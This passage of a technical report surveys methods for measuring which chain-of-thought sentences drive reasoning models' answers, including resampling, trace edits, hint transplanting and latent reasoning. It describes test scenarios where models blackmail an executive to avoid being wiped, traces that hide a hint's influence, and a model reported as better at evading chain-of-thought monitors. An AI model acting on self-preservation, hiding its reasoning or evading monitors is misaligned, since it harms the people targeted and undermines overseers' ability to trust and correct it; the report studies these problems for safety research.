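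$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A'$ is the answer after a replacement, $A$ is the answer with the original sentence, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

Suppose 80 of the 100 rollouts with the sentence reach the right answer, and the other 20 all give the same wrong one. Without the sentence, the model writes something similar 60 times and something different 40 times, and 10 of those 40 rollouts reach the right answer. The importance is

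$$0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.80} + 0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.20} \approx 0.70$$

If the researcher kept the 60 similar replacements and 80 per cent of those succeeded, the overall success rate would be 58 per cent and the importance only 0.13.

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition problems from the MATH dataset, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98 per cent of rollouts already gave the same answer.

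They also measured importance by forcing the model to answer 100 times after each sentence and comparing those answers with 100 forced one sentence earlier. Calculations changed the forced answers most. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as backtracking, scored highest, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. Resampling gave the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

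Both results can be right. Once a model has produced a plan to convert a number to decimal, the calculations follow almost automatically. Each calculation changes the answer the model would give if interrupted, but deleting it has little effect because the model does it again. A plan doesn't change that answer yet, but deleting it has a large effect because it determines which calculations come next.

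The similarity filter may exaggerate this contrast. Embedding models capture a sentence's topic better than its exact numbers, so "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 25" could easily count as similar. The filter would then discard rollouts where the calculation gave a different result. The 0.8 threshold is also the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of meaning.

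### Steps the model almost always writes

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a different measure, the *advantage* of a step:

$$\text{advantage} = Q - V$$

$V$ is the share of rollouts that succeed when the model continues from the text before the step, and $Q$ is the share that succeed when it continues from the text including the step. Success can mean reaching the correct answer or the same answer as the original trace. Unlike a KL divergence, the advantage can be negative, so it distinguishes helpful steps from harmful ones.

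The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the model writes a certain step 95 per cent of the time, and succeeds in 80 per cent of rollouts with the step and 10 per cent without it. Then $V$ is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765, and the advantage is only 0.035. The counterfactual importance is about 1.15, which is very high. The importance is high because the answer depends heavily on the step, and the advantage is small because the model rarely omits it.

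A sample of 100 rollouts would contain only about five without this step. Most likely none or one of those five would succeed, which is too few to estimate a success rate of 10 per cent. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original. They found that this is more likely for calculations than for plans, because resampled calculations differ less often.

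### The base-16 problem

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the correct trace, the model starts with the shortcut and reaches 20 in sentence 8. Sentence 12 wonders whether a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from there. It then calculates

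$$6 \times 65{,}536 + 6 \times 4{,}096 + 6 \times 256 + 6 \times 16 + 6 = 419{,}430$$

This number lies between $2^{18}$ = 262,144 and $2^{19}$ = 524,288, so it has 19 bits, as the model writes in sentence 41. The model then writes that this contradicts its earlier answer of 20, checks its arithmetic, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. It alternates between the two answers for a few more sentences before every rollout ends with 19.

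When Bogdan and colleagues resampled this trace, accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering misses this effect because a model stopped after sentence 13 has only proposed a conversion, and the only finished answer in the text is 20. The number 19 first appears 28 sentences later. Rollouts show the effect because they let the model carry out the conversion before it answers.

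The same limitation applies to the commitment boundary, which Scalena and colleagues located by forcing an answer after every sentence. In a trace like this one, the boundary would probably fall near sentence 41, where the model first states 19, even though sentence 13 had already made that answer much more likely. The boundary would help a researcher find when the answer became available, but not that sentence 13 led to it.

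Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer. One of those two, like sentence 13, proposed converting to decimal first, so only the embedding score determines whether it counts as a different sentence. The other three led to a wrong answer, including one in which the model wrote out the first digit as 0110, showing the decisive zero.

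A second cause of the answer 19 could have hidden the importance of sentence 13. Sentence 12 had already mentioned leading zeros. If half of the rollouts without sentence 13 had followed up that remark and reached 19, sentence 13 would have scored much lower, even though the original trace would have relied on the decimal conversion just as much. As with redundant components in activation patching, a low score doesn't show that the model didn't use the sentence.

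*Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling* (Merck, 2025) examined the incorrect trace for the same problem and found no single point where it went wrong. In the trace's summary, the model writes that the number needs only 19 bits without leading zeros, but it answers 20 on the grounds that people usually convert each base-16 digit to four bits. The trace contained the right number, but the final answer was wrong because of how the model interpreted the question. The high score of sentence 13 therefore applies to one trace and doesn't show that converting to decimal generally leads this model to 19.

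### Effects on later sentences

Rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence $S_k$ appears, in any similar wording, with and without an earlier sentence $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_k) = P(S_k \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(S_k \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

The paper's example problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A remark that the difference seemed large raised the probability of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. The scores can also be negative. Adding up all the 4s lowered by 0.22 the probability that the model would check them again.

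Some of the smaller links may be noise. As with patching, comparing two sets of 100 rollouts can give a standard error of about 0.07, and the filter leaves even fewer rollouts in one of the groups. Bogdan and colleagues also list a link of 0.06, which is smaller than that standard error.

These scores attribute one unit of a trace to another, which *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) says resampling doesn't do. The paper also objects, correctly, that resampling takes a lot of compute and that its scores are not local. For example, the effect of sentence 12 on sentence 60 includes the effects of everything the model wrote differently in between. Attention suppression removes these indirect effects by keeping the text fixed, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

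### Thirty million tokens for one trace

An average trace in this study has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence and, on average, half the trace still to write, resampling one trace takes

$$144 \times 100 = 14{,}400 \text{ rollouts}$$

$$14{,}400 \times 2{,}104 \approx 30.3 \text{ million tokens}$$

Resampling all 20 traces takes about 600 million tokens. The number of tokens needed grows with the square of a trace's length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many places to cut and twice as much text to regenerate after each cut. For a trace of 42,000 tokens, the same procedure would take about three billion tokens. Macar and colleagues name this amount of computation as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to studying models offline than to monitoring them in use.

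Researchers can save most of this if they only want to find one error. Merck assumes that the chance of a correct answer is constant up to some sentence $\tau$ and then drops to a lower constant:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{before } \tau \\ p_2 & \text{from } \tau \text{ on} \end{cases}$$

After each rollout, an algorithm updates its estimate of $\tau$ and makes the next cut where one more rollout should narrow the estimate most. The algorithm usually found a plausible error with about 100 rollouts, roughly a hundredth of the number needed for an exhaustive search.

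The saving depends on the trace containing one error from which the model rarely recovers, but real traces often contain several errors and corrections. Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than a wrong step. At one sentence that Merck's method flagged, many rollouts repeated the same calculation until they reached the token limit, without giving an answer. The method also gives no information about the other 143 sentences.

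*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes can reliably identify important sentences from the model's activations. Researchers could use these probes to choose which sentences to resample. But a probe trained on resampling scores also learns the errors in them. If the similarity filter undervalues calculations, for example, the probe will undervalue them too.

### Resilience

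Deleting a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can generate the idea again three sentences later. The final answer then stays the same, and the sentence looks unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore delete the idea each time it returns. They resample from the deleted sentence's position and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they cut the trace at the new sentence and resample again. The original sentence's resilience is the number of rounds in which its idea returns.

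They then compare the original sentence with rollouts in which its content never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

The only change from the earlier formula is the phrase "for all $j \ge i$", which requires every later sentence, not just the replacement, to differ from the original.

This condition can introduce selection bias. Suppose the model blackmails someone in 50 of 100 rollouts. A sentence that announces the plan appears in 45 of those 50 and in 10 of the others, where the model considers the plan but drops it. Suppose also that the sentence has no effect and only reports a decision the model has already made. If a researcher keeps only rollouts without the sentence, 5 with blackmail and 40 without it remain. The blackmail rate appears to fall from 50 to 11 per cent only because of which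 rollouts were kept.

The repeated procedure should reduce this bias, because Macar and colleagues rewrite a trace where the idea returns instead of discarding the trace immediately. Some bias probably remains, because the search stops after a maximum number of rounds and the comparison excludes traces that still contain the idea. These may be the traces where the idea is most persistent.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

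Macar and colleagues used these measures to study why reasoning models resort to blackmail in a test scenario adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

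Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of all types in every model and disappeared after about one to four rounds. All sentence types scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance, but on the stricter measure plans scored noticeably higher than self-preservation sentences, which scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate were near 50 per cent, these scores would correspond to a change of about two to four percentage points. Self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect when Macar and colleagues inserted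 them into traces.

They conclude that these sentences look more like rationalisations than causes, and that the decision comes from recognising leverage over Kyle and forming a plan. They call the self-preservation result a null finding, not definitive evidence. This caution is justified because deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails that announce the wipe in place. The model can still read them at every later token, so it could act to preserve itself without writing that down. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sentence has little effect, but much weaker evidence about whether self-preservation motivates the model.

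The scores are also surprisingly low. If two sets of 100 rollouts came from the same distribution, with blackmail in about half of them, sampling noise alone would produce a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average. The reported scores are several times lower. Unless Macar and colleagues pooled rollouts across sentences, this suggests that the outcome was already almost certain where most of these sentences appeared, so no sentence there could have had much effect.

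The high scores for plans also need cautious interpretation. Their example of a planning sentence describes an email that would threaten to expose Kyle's affair. A trace that never contains anything like this is unlikely to end in blackmail, whether or not writing the plan down affects the outcome. The selection bias described above would therefore be strongest for such sentences.

### On-policy and off-policy edits

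A researcher can also insert a sentence, rather than delete one, and see whether behaviour changes. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. For off-policy sentences, they wrote their own or took them from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations at the insertion point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

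The off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero on the rate of blackmail and, in a second scenario, on the rate of whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Choosing positions at random instead of the five most important ones gave similar results.

Macar and colleagues also measured how often the model changed its plan right after an insertion. Here the differences are much smaller:

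| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences shifted the plan only about three percentage points more often than handwritten ones, and in mathematics they did so less often. A shift in the next few words is evidently a poor predictor of where the trace will end. Macar and colleagues looked at only the 128 characters after the insertion, about two sentences, and the model may return to its original plan later.

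A plan can also shift without making blackmail less likely. In one example, after a handwritten question about whether this is really the right approach, the model's reasoning moves from Kyle's passcode to how to exploit his affair. This counts as a plan shift, but it takes the model closer to blackmail.

The advantage of on-policy sentences doesn't seem to come from style alone, because sentences the same model had written in other contexts worked no better than handwritten ones. An on-policy sentence responds to what the model has just written, so it may also be more specific. For example, a doubt the model raises at that point may name a flaw in the current plan, while "But I'm not sure" could refer to anything. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a sentence's specificity from that of its probability. However, when an agent used token probabilities to construct sentences the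 model was likely to write, they also had less effect than resampled ones.

On-policy sampling is also impractical for testing sentences the model rarely writes. If a model would raise an ethical objection at a certain point only once in 10,000 samples, it takes about 10,000 samples to get one example. In a trace already committed to blackmail, the objections that might stop it are probably among the rarest sentences. An off-policy objection is easy to insert, but a weak effect could mean either that the objection doesn't matter or that the model treats it as something it didn't write.

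This ambiguity affects other measures too. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a trace, forces an answer, and calls a step "decorative" if the step has minimal effect on that answer. In the addition experiments described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B often ignored an altered number, even though it may rely on the original number when the trace is unaltered. A step labeled decorative could therefore be one that the model normally uses.

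### Recovery from edited traces

Reasoning models usually recover from edits to their traces, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They tested nine open models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and made one of seven edits:

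- harmless edits: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- noise: random characters in the last step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia in its place
- misleading edits: a wrong step, a false mathematical claim, or the start of reasoning about another topic

The original model then continued each edited trace eight times, for a total of 2.9 million rollouts. Von Recum and colleagues counted a trace as robust if at least five of the eight continuations gave the right answer. Robustness was close to perfect in most cases, though lower for early edits and for the smallest model. For the strongest models, robustness stayed above 99 per cent even after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

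These figures come from easy problems, because von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model had solved. One wrong step might do far more damage on the problems Bogdan and colleagues used, which the model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time. A model that can easily solve a problem can also ignore the edited trace and start again, so a high recovery rate doesn't mean that the original steps were unnecessary.

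Traces often became longer after an edit, which a score based only on answers would not reflect. A Wikipedia paragraph increased the length by 53 to 665 per cent on average, depending on the model. Most edits also sharply raised the share of sentences that questioned the preceding reasoning. This share was about 15 per cent in unedited traces, and it returned to normal within about five sentences.

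Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When a non-reasoning model reworded the partial trace without changing its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7 per cent, both in the reworded text and in the text that followed. Seven of the nine models then wrote traces that were 22 to 62 per cent shorter, while the other two wrote traces more than three times as long. On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the deliberate errors.

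Von Recum and colleagues infer that doubt helps models recover. To test this, they added "Wait" after the edits on the logic problems. It helped most when the edit inserted the start of reasoning about another topic, raising the share of robust traces by up to 20.5 percentage points. For the other edits, the average gain was at most about 3 points. Doubt therefore seems to matter most when the model has to detect that its reasoning has left the problem. The paraphrase also made the traces more polished, and the models may have continued in that style and stopped early for reasons largely unrelated to doubt.

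The paraphrasing result is also a problem for counterfactual importance, which treats sentences with the same meaning as interchangeable. If wording alone can change how often a model checks its work, some of the replacements that the similarity filter discards may also have changed the model's behavior, although rewording one sentence is a much smaller change than paraphrasing a whole trace.

### Patterns across many traces

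Resampling from one trace shows what could have happened near that trace. Researchers have begun to study how a model usually approaches a problem by collecting hundreds of complete traces for the same prompt and grouping sentences that mean the same thing. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and each trace becomes a path through it. In a coarse version, the nodes are strategies, and the correct base-16 trace would move from counting digits to converting to decimal, back to counting digits and back to the decimal result. The graph would show how often the model takes each route and how often each route leads to 19.

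The groups depend on the same embeddings as before. If a program merges any two sentences whose similarity exceeds a threshold, a chain of small differences can join sentences that have nothing in common. If it requires every pair in a group to be similar, it may split one idea into several nodes. Early graphs of this kind have had some success in predicting how an unfinished trace will end, but the predictions are still far from reliable.

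Merck gives one case in which the grouping worked well. In an incorrect trace for the page-number problem, the model writes that a set of numbers ending in 1 to 8 contains no 4 in the units place. This mistake appears in about a quarter of rollouts from that point. With the threshold of 0.8, the 100 replacements for the sentence fell into three groups, with the mistake clearly in its own group. This supports the threshold for one sentence with an unusually distinct error.

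Collecting many traces can also reduce the number of rollouts needed per sentence. In an experiment on job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, sampled only one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference between one rollout from before a sentence and one from after it can only be −1, 0 or 1. But the average difference over 1,000 similar sentences has a standard error of only about two percentage points if the rollouts are independent.

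The rollouts are still necessary because counting which sentences occur with which answers can be misleading. In those traces, the model answered no 99 per cent of the time after writing "Therefore, the answer is no". The earlier text had already determined the answer, and the sentence itself had almost no effect.

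## Influences the written reasoning does not show

Resampling can show that a sentence in a trace changes the answer, but not that the sentence accurately reports why the model gave it.

Suppose a model would normally answer C to a multiple-choice question. The prompt adds "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model answers B. Its trace could contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the trace | Affects the answer | Reports the real reason |
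|---|---|---|
| "The professor says B, so I'll start from there." | yes | yes |
| "B fits the definition best", written because of the hint | yes | no |
| "I followed the professor", written after the model has settled on B | no | yes |
| "B is also the more common term", written after the model has settled on B | no | no |

Sentences in a trace like "B fits the definition best" would score highly in a resampling experiment because deleting them would change the answer, but someone reading the trace would still not learn about the professor.

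### The case against traces as explanations

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a written chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses every relevant cause. By this definition, a trace that truthfully reports a bad reason is unfaithful. In this section, "faithful" means only that the trace truthfully reports why the model gave its answer.

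An estimated 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

A model's written reasoning can omit influences on its answer. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In a later test that placed hints about the answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Chua and Evans found acknowledgement rates of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. Reasoning training may therefore make models more likely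 to acknowledge hints, though the rate also depends heavily on the test, as the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show.

A model may also correct an error in its steps without saying so. For example, it may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. Barez and colleagues also cite the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph showed features that look up approximate sums alongside features for exact addition, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits. This example is weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because the model wrote the description after its answer.

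Barez and colleagues think the architecture is partly responsible. A transformer computes along many paths at once, so a trace that describes one sequence of steps must leave something out. They acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from smaller models.

The main reply is that, because of the depth limit described earlier, the text must carry information that the answer depends on when a computation is too long for one forward pass. Macar and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues for this argument and use it to defend their own reading of the blackmail traces. However, a person might not be able to understand this information, since a model could in principle write its results in a code, like the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number.

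The two positions mostly concern different kinds of influence, so they conflict less than they seem to. Following a professor's hint takes little computation. The hint stays in the prompt, where every later forward pass can access it through attention, so the model never needs to write it down. The same is true of a preference for option B. The hardest cases for the reply to explain are competition mathematics problems on which models made unjustified leaps and still reached the right answer, although a model that remembers the answer doesn't need a long computation either.

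A trace is therefore more likely to reveal the steps of a long calculation than a bias in how the model chose those steps.

### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues tested how an unmentioned hint affects a trace. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model Bogdan and colleagues had studied, multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a professor's hint that favoured a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer more common by over 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then repeated three steps for every sentence in the trace:

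1. Cut the trace after that sentence.
2. Place the text before the cut in a new prompt that contains the same question but no hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record its answers.

After sentence $i$, this gives an estimate of

$$p_i = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{question without hint}, S_1, \dots, S_i)$$

The hinted answer became more common as more of the trace was included. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model continuing the trace had never seen the hint, but it didn't immediately reject the biased reasoning.

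Macar and colleagues also compared all their traces with and without hints, and found that "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint. The hint may therefore work partly by making the model reconsider less. Nobody could notice this from one trace, because the evidence is that a word appears less often.

They call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack, and the reasoning is otherwise genuine. They contrast this with the view that the answer is fixed from the start and the model generates an argument to justify it. As evidence for nudging, they note that hints fail to change the answer more than 80 per cent of the time. But the traces in this experiment come from cases where the hint did change the answer, so that figure is weak evidence about them. A gradual rise could also occur if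 B was already fixed before the model started writing, since each new argument for B would make B more likely.

Another problem is that the chosen traces all end with the hinted answer. Almost any trace that ends with a given answer should make that answer more likely as the model reads more of it. To separate the effect of the hint, a researcher could transplant traces that reached the same answer without a hint and compare the two probability curves. If the curves looked the same, the gradual rise would be a property of traces that end in that answer, with or without a hint. The experiment still shows that text can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

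### What transplanting shares with patching

Macar and colleagues compare their method to activation patching. Both methods copy something from one run into another that differs in one respect, which in this case is the hint.

The same method, applied to a random sample of hinted traces, could estimate how much of the hint's effect comes through the written reasoning. Suppose the model answers B in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and 50 per cent with it. If it answers B in 45 per cent of runs when it continues from those traces with the hint removed, the written reasoning accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points. The other 5 depend on the model still being able to read the hint when it answers.

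Transplanting can't show which attention heads read the hint or which layers turn it into a preference for one sentence over another, because the new run recomputes every activation from the text and keeps none from the hinted run.

The finding about "Wait" suggests a way to look for these influences. A researcher could place the same partial trace after a prompt with a hint for B and after a prompt with a hint for C, then compare the logit of "Wait" at the end. Because the two inputs would have the same length and differ in one letter, and the output would be a single token, ordinary activation patching could identify the components through which the hint changes that logit. But this would explain only one of the many small decisions that the hint affects.

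### Names on a résumé

A candidate's name can also influence a model's hiring decision without the written reasoning showing it. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the name, which was stereotypically associated with a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. Ethnicity and gender almost never appear as reasons in such reasoning traces.

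They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied. On average, 46.3 per cent of the answers favoured an interview. They grouped similar sentences and estimated each group's effect by resampling, as described earlier. Calling the candidate overqualified made an interview much less likely. Information unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, also often counted against the candidate.

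Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often in the traces for Black women than in those for White men. The correlation between a sentence's effect and this difference in frequency was 0.25 (p = 0.004), so the effect accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the difference.

To estimate how much of the gap between the two candidates the sentences could explain, Macar and colleagues fitted a mediation regression, which splits the total effect of the name into two parts:

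$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \sum_i a_i b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the difference in how often sentence group $i$ appears for the two candidates, and $b_i$ is how strongly its appearance predicts an interview with the other groups and the name held fixed. Suppose the model would interview the Black woman in 52 per cent of runs and the White man in 40 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. If praise for experience appears in 50 per cent of her traces and 30 per cent of his, and predicts a 30-point higher chance of an interview, that group accounts for 0.2 × 30 = 6 points of the gap. If all the groups together account for 9.3 points, the sentences mediate 77.5 per cent of the effect.

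That is the average share Macar and colleagues report across the eight résumés. The mediation was statistically significant for five of them.

The sentences may not have caused 77.5 per cent of the gap. The regression uses only complete traces, without resampling, so it can't distinguish a sentence that changes the decision from one that only states it. "Therefore, the answer is no" would look like a strong mediator, because it would appear more often for the candidate the model rejects more often. The researchers controlled which name the model was given, but not which sentences it wrote, so something earlier in the trace could have influenced both the sentences and the decision.

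The average also includes the three résumés without a significant result. With 500 traces per version, the difference between two interview rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the true difference is only a few points, the share mediated can vary widely by chance, because the calculation divides by the measured difference.

The unexplained 22.5 per cent may still come through the text, because the regression records only whether a type of sentence appeared and misses differences in wording or order. The resampling scores are better evidence that particular sentences matter. The regression roughly estimates how much the name's influence overlaps with visible differences in the traces.

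### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

A trace can be useful for oversight without being fully faithful. If a model writes that it plans to delete a file without permission, a monitor can stop it even if the trace leaves out why. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can identify such aspects of its behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues write that monitoring chains of thought has proved effective at detecting misbehaviour, but that different training procedures, different data or further scaling could make it less effective.

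In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. Its system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

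OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, including some where researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show what a model can do when asked to hide something, but not how often it leaves things out in normal use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that looks unrelated, and it considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. It also concludes that researchers need ways to audit models without relying on the trace.

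Some of the public concern followed reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, writes that the only readable output of a looped model is its final answer. This is not true of Astra, which also writes a trace that OpenAI's tests examine. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

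In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, written two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) suggest that architecture is one of several causes. They studied how well models reason without a written trace and how well models can control what they write in one. Base models that predict text better, and models with some architectural changes, reasoned better without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. According to an excerpt in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later system card, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

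The reply to Barez and colleagues also becomes weaker as models get better at reasoning without a trace. It applies only when a model needs the text, and if a newer model can solve a problem in one forward pass, its trace no longer has to contain the intermediate results.

### Models that pass vectors between steps

Latent reasoning models don't write out some or all of their intermediate steps. In the type that resembles an ordinary reasoning model most closely, the last layer's activation goes straight back into the first layer as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes this with two equations, which in simplified form are

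$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is the last-layer activation at the newest position, and $e_{t+1}$ is the model's next input vector. The function $g$ either copies the activation or passes it through a small trained network. Most of the studies below include two models of this type, Coconut and CODI. After a fixed number of latent steps, often six, these models return to generating ordinary text.

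Because the model doesn't sample a token between latent steps, three of the five obstacles listed at the start of this report disappear there: randomness, discreteness and non-differentiability. The influence of one step on the next has an ordinary derivative:

$$\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t+1}} \; g'(h_t)$$

A gradient can run from the answer back through all six latent steps, but not through written tokens. Activation patching is also easier, because the third latent step of one run has an obvious counterpart in another. Running the same prompt twice gives the same vectors, so one comparison is enough to show what a patch did.

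Resampling does not work when the reasoning steps are latent, because there is no distribution of steps to sample from and no text to show whether two steps mean the same thing. A researcher can replace a latent vector with one from another prompt or add noise to it, but the result may be a vector that the model would never produce itself. On-policy edits to written traces avoid this problem because the model generates the replacements.

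### Whether latent steps do any work

Before interpreting latent steps, researchers need to check that the model uses them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of the six steps and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six.

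On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all of them. Models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98 per cent of their tokens to reach their final answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute Coconut's success on such puzzles to training rather than to a search along many paths at once, as earlier work had. Latent models are trained on worked solutions, and the usual comparison models are not. To test this explanation, they trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text or use latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training. On the puzzles, the accuracy of latent reasoning was then within 0.4 percentage points of that of answering immediately.

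Stopping early did change the answers on school-level mathematics problems. But in the models with shared training, latent reasoning beat immediate answers by at most 5.9 percentage points and was slightly worse in two of four cases. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Conclusions about what latent steps contain therefore come from models that don't gain much from those steps.

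### Decoding, patching and steering latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to convert each latent vector into tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model, "30" was the top token at one latent step, "40" at a later one and "70" at the end.

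Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this check by searching the ten highest-ranked tokens at each step for a complete solution. The search found one for up to 65 to 93 per cent of the problems that the models answered correctly. Some matches may be accidental, since the search checks ten tokens at each step and accepts any of up to ten solutions to a problem. A second method guards against this by changing the prompt and checking that the decoded tokens change as expected. For example, if Carmen solved four crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 40. With this method, they could verify a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

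These models may also be unusually easy to interpret because they learned from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces written steps with latent vectors one step at a time, which encourages the model to store the intermediate results those steps contained. A model that learned latent reasoning only from rewards for correct answers might store something quite different.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained CODI on chains of polynomial calculations, and the logit lens showed an intermediate result emerging during the latent steps. The study then used activation patching to find out which route the model relied on, copying activations from clean runs into corrupted ones at the input, the latent steps and the boundary before the answer. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises several studies of CODI, which found intermediate results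 in its latent vectors, but also shortcuts on longer chains and a route by which late inputs can reach the answer without passing through the latent computation. A researcher who only decoded the vectors could therefore find a correct intermediate result that the model didn't use.

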